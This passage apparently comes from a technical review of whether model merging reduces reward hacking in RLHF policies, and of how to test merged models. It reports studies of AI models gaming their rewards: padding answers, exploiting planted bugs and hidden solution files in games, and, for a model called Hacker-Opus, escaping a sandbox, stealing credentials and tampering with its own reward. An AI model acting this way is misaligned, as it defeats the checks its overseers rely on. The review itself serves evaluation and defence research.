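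Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to a difference in size. The refusal model had about 29 times as much training data as the other model, and its task vector was four to five times longer in every layer. When they retrained the refusal model on the same amount of data as the other, the linear merge refused 58.8% of jailbreaks, but its judgement of harm fell slightly further, to 10.5%, so size can't be the whole explanation. The merged models also kept between 49% and 65% of the attention heads that judging harm depends on and still couldn't do it, so nobody could have predicted from the weights which behaviour would survive.

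This was supervised training on one very small model, so it is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen, but it raises two concerns about reward hacking. First, refusing everything suspicious is a crude habit compared with the skill of grading harm. Padding and flattery are also crude habits, so they may outlast the skills they displaced. Second, a run that hacks its reward heavily often moves far from the starting model, as WARP's run without a KL penalty did. If its task vector is also longer than the others, it may have a disproportionate effect on an equal average.

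### One reward model or several

When all the runs use the same reward model, each run can exploit any of that model's errors. WARP's runs were especially alike because they differed only in prompt order. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, padding, flattery and similar habits appear under human feedback, AI feedback and preference tuning alike, and a policy can produce them more easily than better reasoning. Most runs will probably learn them. More unusual exploits depend more on chance, because RL can reinforce an answer only after the policy has happened to write it.

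Averaging doesn't reduce the expected strength of a hack. If each run has a 20% chance of learning one, a single run has it at full strength one time in five, and a linear average of several runs has it at 20% of full strength on average. Averaging makes the strength less variable, and whether that helps depends on how strong the hack must be before it affects answers. If five runs each have an independent 20% chance of learning the hack, and it appears in the merged model only when at least three of them did, the chance of seeing it falls from 20% for a single run to about 6% for the merged model.

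| Chance that one run learns the hack | Chance that the merged model shows it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

Under this assumption, averaging works like a majority vote, making rare hacks rarer and common hacks more common. If one run's contribution is instead enough for a hack to appear in the merged model, the hack with a 20% chance per run appears in 67% of merged models, though in a milder form.

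Training the runs on different rewards removes the errors' common source only if the rewards really have different errors. Let each reward consist of something useful, uᵢ, and the same taste for length:

rᵢ = uᵢ + c · length

For any weights μ that add up to one, the combined reward is

μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ = μ₁u₁ + μ₂u₂ + c · length

If the reward models all overvalue length by the same amount, their weighted average does too, whatever the weights. Where Lemma 1 holds, some merge is optimal for this combined reward, but the reward still overvalues length. *Bone Soups* can produce negative coefficients, but these don't reduce the bias as long as the coefficients sum to one.

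Averaging policies has the same limit. If one run made answers 60 words longer and another made them 100 words longer, a linear average of the two would probably add at least 60 words. A coefficient search can find the least affected mixture. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines models at inference time, using the coefficients that maximise a gold reward on a sample of prompts. But a search can't find an unbiased mixture if all the available models have the same bias.

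A developer could also train a model to show the bias, compute its task vector and subtract that from the policy. Song and Zheng report that strong subtraction often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while more cautious merging may not remove enough of the problem. The same arithmetic can also remove a model's safety training.

Averaging helps more when the biases point in opposite directions. If one reward favours long answers and another penalises them, some merging weight λ should balance the two. *WARP* includes an experiment of this kind, which is the most direct evidence of how merging policies affects a known hack.

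### Answer length in WARP

WARP's policies wrote longer answers as KL rose. Ramé and colleagues found that repeating the whole procedure strengthened this effect, so that at the same KL, policies from the third iteration wrote longer answers than those from the first.

The iterations were compared at equal KL, so the third iteration's longer answers can't be explained simply by the model drifting further from its starting point. Something in the repeated training and merging had shifted what the policy learned towards longer answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of merging, because the third iteration's model had gone through more of both.

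To counter the bias, the team trained one policy with a length penalty that subtracted 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length. If the units are tokens, 320 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.16, which equals the difference between the reward levels that WARP's fixed-anchor runs reached at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The penalised policy's answers became much shorter during training, while those of the unpenalised policies became longer.

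The team then merged the penalised policy with an unpenalised one by spherical interpolation. The merged policy had less of the length bias and a better trade-off between reward and KL. Ramé and colleagues think the improvement came from greater diversity, because two policies trained on different objectives solve the task in different ways.

This fits the simple model, in which a spherical merge would add about 71 words if the unpenalised run added 100 and the penalised run added none. It is also encouraging that reward rose while length fell. A reward model that favours long answers would tend to score shorter ones lower, so the extra reward probably came from something other than padding.

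The result is narrow. The team knew about the bias beforehand and could write a penalty for it. The merge diluted the bias because one run had been trained against it, which would not be true of a merge of two unpenalised runs. They used only one penalised run, and did not compare the merge with a single run under a milder penalty, which might have shortened answers just as well with half the training.

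Length was also the only hack *WARP* measured in this way. The paper had no control reward, so it can't show whether the merged policies flattered more, sounded overconfident, or exploited the reward model in ways nobody had listed.

### Less hacking or less optimisation

Linear averaging lowers the merged model's KL divergence from the starting model, and that alone may explain any drop in reward hacking.

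Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve shows how misleading this could be. If d is the square root of KL and the gold score is d · (3 − log d), the score peaks at a KL of about 55 and falls to 5.0 at a KL of 200. Suppose that averaging two runs that have reached a KL of 200 halves the KL to 100, and that the merged model falls on the same curve. Its gold score would be 7.0, but stopping either run at a KL of 100 would have given the same score with half the training, so averaging would not have removed any particular flaw.

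A fairer comparison holds KL equal. The developer can stop the single run earlier, or interpolate it towards the starting model, so that its KL matches the merged model's. In the simple model, two task vectors at right angles, merged and scaled to the length of one, carry 141% of a habit that both runs learned and 71% of a habit that only one learned. If KL depends mainly on that length, a merged policy should show more of the common hacks, and more of the common improvements, than a single run at the same KL. The longer answers of WARP's third iteration are only weak evidence for this, because the first iteration was already a merge.

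Because KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods, we can instead compare models with equal control reward. If the merged policy and the single run have the same control reward, the one with the higher proxy reward has collected more reward that doesn't show up in the control reward.

The arithmetic gives a different answer when the control reward is matched. Suppose that reward comes mostly from what both runs learned. Matching it means scaling the merged policy until the shared habits are back at 100%, which leaves the one-run habits at 50%. Merging would then seem to leave shared hacks unchanged and reduce the others. A study could therefore report that merging worsens padding or leaves it unchanged, depending on what it held equal. Hacks that only one run learned should fall in either comparison.

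### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

Learning to exploit a reward can lead to much worse behaviour than padding. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), tested whether training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. The study defined misalignment as showing malicious intent towards people or promoting illegal or unethical acts, and tested for it with 44 unrelated prompts. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not produce this broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

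Broad misalignment did appear when o3-mini, a reasoning model, was trained with graders that rewarded insecure code and incorrect answers about health, law and car maintenance. This was not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the graders were built to reward bad answers. But it shows that a score alone, without examples of bad behavior to imitate, can spread misconduct beyond the training task.

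*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming results at a larger scale. Researchers at Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

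Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no way to earn reward through misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. The OpenAI and Anthropic results differ in severity, but in both the misconduct mostly involved scoring and oversight. A developer relying on ordinary alignment tests could therefore merge such a model without knowing about its misconduct.

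The OpenAI study also suggests that several runs could share this wider misconduct even when their particular tricks differ. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, the team found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined, whether the training data covered medicine, cars or code. Suppressing the feature reduced the misalignment.

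Reward hacking in different fields may share a component. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to hacking and adjusted the activity along them while the model worked. Adjusting along directions found in coding environments also reduced hacking in other fields.

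Suppose one run learns to rewrite tests and another to invent citations, and both strengthen the same tendency to pursue a high score. Averaging would halve the strength of each trick but keep the shared tendency at full strength. This is a conjecture, since both studies looked at activity inside a model, not task vectors, and no one has checked whether the common features survive a merge. If they do, further training may be a better remedy than averaging. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues completely removed the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code by training it further on 200 harmless examples.

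### Merging a bad model with a good one

Experiments on safety suggest that averaging does not reliably dilute the behaviour of a single bad source model, though in theory it should. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, according to a summary by Choudhary and colleagues. This is consistent with the simple model of averaging, because half of a strong habit can still be enough to produce the behaviour, and averaging also dilutes any safety training that the bad model lacks.

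The second effect appears even in models that nobody trained to misbehave. Hu and colleagues interpolated the fully post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards the versions that had only been pre-trained. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell as the pre-trained model's share grew, and settled near that model's level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat.

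Hu and colleagues argue that such a merge must be at least as safe as the pre-trained model alone, which anyone can already download. Their measurements give some support to this for the two models they tested, but the general claim doesn't follow. Merged models can score below both source models, as several merges of RL-trained maths models did. A merge may also keep enough skill at following instructions to be more useful for causing harm than the pre-trained model, while losing much of the effect of refusal training.

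No published experiment appears to have merged a policy known to hack its reward with a clean one and then measured a broad range of hacks. WARP's merge with the length-penalised policy comes closest, but it covers only one mild, well-understood hack. Hammoud and colleagues studied unsafe models, which did not necessarily hack any reward.

Hacker-Opus would be well suited to the missing test. Averaging it with its starting checkpoint would show whether the misconduct fades in proportion to the training removed or persists until most of that training is gone. Averaging it with a separate run on repaired environments would show whether this reduces the misconduct any more than averaging with the starting checkpoint does. Both tests would need a visible grader, because without one Hacker-Opus already looks aligned before any averaging.

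## How repetition, extrapolation and selection can add reward hacking, and how to test for it

Averaging finished policies doesn't optimise the proxy reward further, but merging procedures often include steps that do. A developer may train again from the merged model, move its weights further in the direction that training moved them, or try many merges and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Each step can add reward hacking even when averaging alone would not.

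### Training again from the merged model

WARP starts each round from the previous round's merged model, moved part of the way back towards the model that the previous round started from. Because it doesn't move back towards the original model, what earlier rounds learned stays in place. Suppose every run makes answers 100 words longer. With two runs per round, task vectors at right angles and η = 0.3, each round keeps about 42 of those words, so the fifth round starts with answers about 170 words longer than the original model's. A habit that only one of the eight earlier runs learned would keep 21% of the strength it had in that run. The shared habit is therefore eight times as strong as the one-run habit after four rounds, compared with twice as strong after one merge.

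Real growth could be slower, since a reward model may stop giving higher scores for extra length once answers are very long. WARP's last step interpolates towards the original starting model, which weakens every habit but doesn't change their relative strengths. Ramé and colleagues write that scaling up this way would require repeated safety assessments to catch risks early.

The best evidence on repeated rounds measured against a control reward comes from work on iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new preferences and retrain the reward model before each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on a small, 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs of answers. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy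 reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They tracked the gold score on 2,000 unseen prompts and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

Repetition reduced hacking when each round started from the original model. In the first round the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, especially at a KL between 50 and 200. Averaging the weights of the successive reward models did about as well as using the newest one alone. *WARM* reported a stronger result for averaging, perhaps because the reward models here were trained on different sets of answers.

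The choice of where each round's policy begins made a large difference.

| Each round starts from | Gold score over the four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original starting model | Improved every round and finished highest |
| An interpolation between the last round's start and its final policy | Improved on average, but badly hacked runs did not recover |
| The last round's final policy | Collapsed again in round 2, and its mean never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

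The interpolation in the middle row uses the same formula as WARP. It helped, but moving a policy part of the way back did not fix it once it had hacked heavily. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row partly to lost variety. After long optimisation, a policy gives much the same answer every time, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward.

WARP could do better or worse than this. The study's results are probably too optimistic for WARP in one respect, because WARP keeps one reward model throughout, so no later round corrects the errors that earlier rounds exploited. They are too pessimistic in other respects, because the study used tiny reward models and a very weak KL penalty. Interpolation worked noticeably better with reward models of 160 million parameters. The study also interpolated single runs and never merged separate ones. Even so, it seems to give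 good reason to check the control reward before starting another round from a merged model, because later rounds may not undo the damage.

### Going past the trained model

Extrapolation multiplies every change that training made to the weights by 1 + α, whether the change improved the model or taught it to hack the reward. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 2% of the time before RLHF and 27% afterwards. If the log-odds of agreeing rise in proportion to the weight change, α = 0.5 raises the rate to 61%.

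WARP's experiments with scaling factors up to η = 2 can't show where quality starts to fall, because the team had no control reward. In the ExPO experiments, Zheng and colleagues used a separate reward model to search for the best α, and they searched far enough to find a peak for the policies they had themselves trained on different shares of one dataset.

| Share of the data used | Best α | Reward before | Reward at best α |
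|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 |

The more training a model had already had, the sooner extrapolation stopped helping. A fixed α is therefore a poor rule, and a heavily trained policy can be extrapolated only a little before the gains stop. The results for the twelve public models are less complete, because seven did best at 0.5, the highest value the team tried, and might have done better at a higher one. The other five peaked between 0.1 and 0.3.

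The peak found by extrapolating is a peak in the reward model's score, which may not be the peak in real quality. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation also amplifies spurious features such as length, and their 40% model began writing much longer answers at very small values of α. The highest rewards typically went to answers of 500 to 600 tokens, although the preferred answers in the training data averaged 319. The scoring model may well favor longer answers too, in which case real quality would start to fall before the score did. Raising the learning rate or training for more epochs made the answers longer and lowered the peak.

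Extrapolation had mixed effects on ordinary benchmarks, so a higher chat score doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. All twelve public models scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, though some gains were tiny. Six of the twelve scored lower on school mathematics, with one Llama-3 model falling from 67.3 to 59.6.

### Choosing the best of many merges

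Trying many merges and keeping the one with the highest score adds optimization pressure on that score, even without further training. Every score contains some error, and the highest-scoring merge tends to be one whose error raised its score. If 100 merges are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is too high by 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average, compared with 1.5 for ten merges.

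Neighbouring merges give similar answers, so their errors are similar too. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overrating shrinks to 2.5 · √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Average overrating of the best of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 |

A fine search along the line between two models is therefore much safer than a search across many source models and merging methods. Correlation between the candidates means that selection adds little error, but the winner's score still includes the error they all share.

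Real candidates also differ in quality. If quality varies as much as the errors do, and the two are independent, the winner is overrated by 1.8 standard deviations but is also better than the average candidate by the same amount. Picking it is still sensible, as long as nobody treats its score as an accurate estimate of its quality.

Part of the error comes from testing on a limited set of prompts. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.045, and the best of 100 independent candidates is overrated by about 0.11. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes this part of the error but doesn't correct mistakes in the reward model. If the reward model overvalues length and the candidates range from a terse policy to a padded one, the search will move towards the padded end however many prompts it uses.

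Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as the pressure rises or changes direction exactly once. They call the point where true reward stops rising and starts to fall the hacking threshold. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the theorem also allows true reward to keep improving.

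Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means optimising the proxy less hard than one could. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the threshold, then sets the number of candidates accordingly. A softer version of best-of-n picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(c · score). The choice is nearly random when c is small and approaches ordinary best-of-n as c grows. They report that hedging gave a better balance between true reward and distance from the starting model than ordinary best-of-n.

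They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. If the proxy scores are evenly distributed, its KL comes within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same proxy reward. It can therefore preview, with little compute and before any training, how the control reward responds to light RLHF. It can't do this for heavy RLHF, because by their formula, reaching a KL of 10 takes about 60,000 samples per answer, and WARP's policies went well past a KL of 50.

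The theorem doesn't apply to merges, because they are not independent draws from one model, but developers can hedge in a similar way by using the proxy to shortlist merges and a small set of trusted judgements to choose among them. They also have reason to distrust an isolated peak, such as λ = 0.4 scoring far above both 0.3 and 0.5, because it is more likely to be noise than a uniquely good mixture.

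### Testing a merged model

Testing a merged model requires one reward for training, another for choosing the coefficients, and a third, the control, used only for the final evaluation. Zheng and colleagues came close to this by selecting α with one model and judging the results with GPT-4. But GPT-4 had also written the preference labels for the policies they trained themselves, so it was not a fully independent judge in those experiments. A control model with different pre-training is preferable, because reward models built on the same base model tend to make the same mistakes.

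Average scores can also hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, after putting both on a common scale. At high KL the distributions diverged in every round, fastest in the first. But two reward models could produce identical distributions while giving their high scores to different answers, so a tester should also measure how well the scores agree on each answer.

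The merged model and its source models should then be compared at equal KL. Interpolation makes this possible with little compute. The developer can use it to place two source models and their merge at six distances each, then have all eighteen versions answer the same 500 prompts. That takes 9,000 answers, less than 1% of what one of WARP's 9,000-step runs generates. For each version, the developer records KL, the control reward and the rate of each known habit, such as padding or agreement with false statements. A second comparison, at equal control reward, guards against the flaws of KL as a measure. Both comparisons should include a single run trained with the whole budget.

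Judges that favour long answers can exaggerate a model's improvement, and this bias accounts for about half of ExPO's apparent gain. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for it, and Zheng and colleagues cite good support for the correction, a correlation of 0.98 with rankings by human users in Chatbot Arena. But it corrects only for length, so a merged model could still score higher through more flattery or more impressive formatting.

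A tester can check for deliberate cheating by planting an exploit and watching whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text games, including Wordle, Battleship and the Tower of Hanoi. The model was given a mock file system containing something it shouldn't use, which in some games was a hidden file with the solution and in others a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or edit what the opponent saw. Software records each use, so the test needs no human or AI judge.

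Twelve released models played each game in five sessions of three rounds, and a session counted as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once.

| Planted exploit | Average share of sessions hacked |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Hidden solution | 12.7% |
| Editing what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

Average rates across the four exploits ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2%. A low rate on one exploit did not predict a low rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions but edited the opponent's view in under 6%. In further experiments with fewer models, an explicit ban on hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it, and a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again if it remembered the earlier games.

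Hacking also became more common as the games got harder, which complicates any comparison of merges. Every game is harder for a merge that has lost some skill, and it may hack more for that reason alone. It could equally hack less, because it is worse at finding the exploit. Roth and colleagues also report how often each model wins without hacking, and a tester should read that rate alongside the hack rate, because a model can score low on both. Gemma 4 31B had the second-lowest hack rate, 9.0%, and the lowest rate of wins without hacking, 39.6%.

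Small samples are another difficulty. Each model's figure for code bugs comes from 25 sessions, so the gap between 28% and 40% is three sessions. To detect that a merge had halved the hack rate from 17% to 8.5%, a tester would need roughly 240 sessions for each model. Even from a large test of this kind, the tester would learn little about padding or flattery, which require no hidden file.

### Tests on merged RLHF policies so far

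Researchers have tried parts of this programme on merged or interpolated policies.

| Test | Closest result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control reward | Wolf and colleagues scored policies trained from an interpolated start | They did not merge separate runs, and their gold model also labelled the training data |
| Comparison at equal KL | Ramé and colleagues compared merged policies with single runs | They measured only the proxy reward and answer length |
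| Length-controlled judging | Zheng and colleagues tested five extrapolated RLHF models | Each came from one run and its own starting model |
| Planted exploits | Roth and colleagues tested released models | They did not compare any model before and after merging |

*Personalized Soups* used human judges as another independent check, and it did merge separately trained RLHF policies. But the judges compared overall preference, and the study did not count specific hacks.

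Gemma 4's low hack rate doesn't show how merging affects reward hacking. Google merged models for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but even if it did so again for Gemma 4, there is no unmerged version to compare it with.

### Steering activations away from reward hacking

If the tests reveal hacking, a developer can discard the merge, train it further, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Meek and colleagues tried adjusting the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which only a hack could pass. An AI judge marked the passages in 103 transcripts where the model hacked or declined to. The team used some of the marked passages to compute a direction u in one layer's activity that separates hacking from declining.

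Let h be the layer's activity at one token and p = u · h its reading along that direction. Capping the reading at a threshold τ means replacing h with

h − max(0, p − τ) · u

With a cap of 2, a reading of 5 drops to 2 and a reading of 1 doesn't change. The alternative is to shift every token by a fixed amount, which is simpler but also disturbs harmless tokens. The team tried both operations with u and with a direction optimised to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely.

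| Setting | Hacked the impossible problems | Solved the ordinary versions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Written rules against hacking | 2% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 63% |
| Optimised direction, fixed push of 16 | 0% | 82% |

The fall in hacking is large and appears across most settings, so it is convincing for this model and these tasks. The effect on how many problems the model solves is harder to estimate. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so 72% is only two solved problems below the baseline. The apparent gain to 82% is the best of 20 steering settings scored on the same problems, so selection probably inflates it.

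Steering only partly carried over to other tasks. On written tasks outside coding, steering along u cut hacking from 42% to 28% with no increase in useless answers. A new direction optimised for those tasks cut hacking to 6%, but useless answers rose from 4% to 11%. The team also had to set aside 91 examples to find out how strongly to steer.

Written rules worked nearly as well as steering and are far easier to apply, but adding one sentence that told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it passing the tests undid most of the benefit. Steering is plausibly more robust, but Meek and colleagues reported no results for it under the same instruction. Steering takes little computation, but the transcripts took about three hours each on an H200 GPU, or roughly 300 GPU-hours in all.

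Applying this to a merged policy would be new. The source models' hacking directions might still work after a merge because the models share an origin, but averaging may have shifted them, so recomputing the direction from the merged model's own transcripts would be safer. The developer should not use the same reading to choose among merges, because that would favour merges whose hacking the reading fails to detect, and the developer would lose an independent warning.
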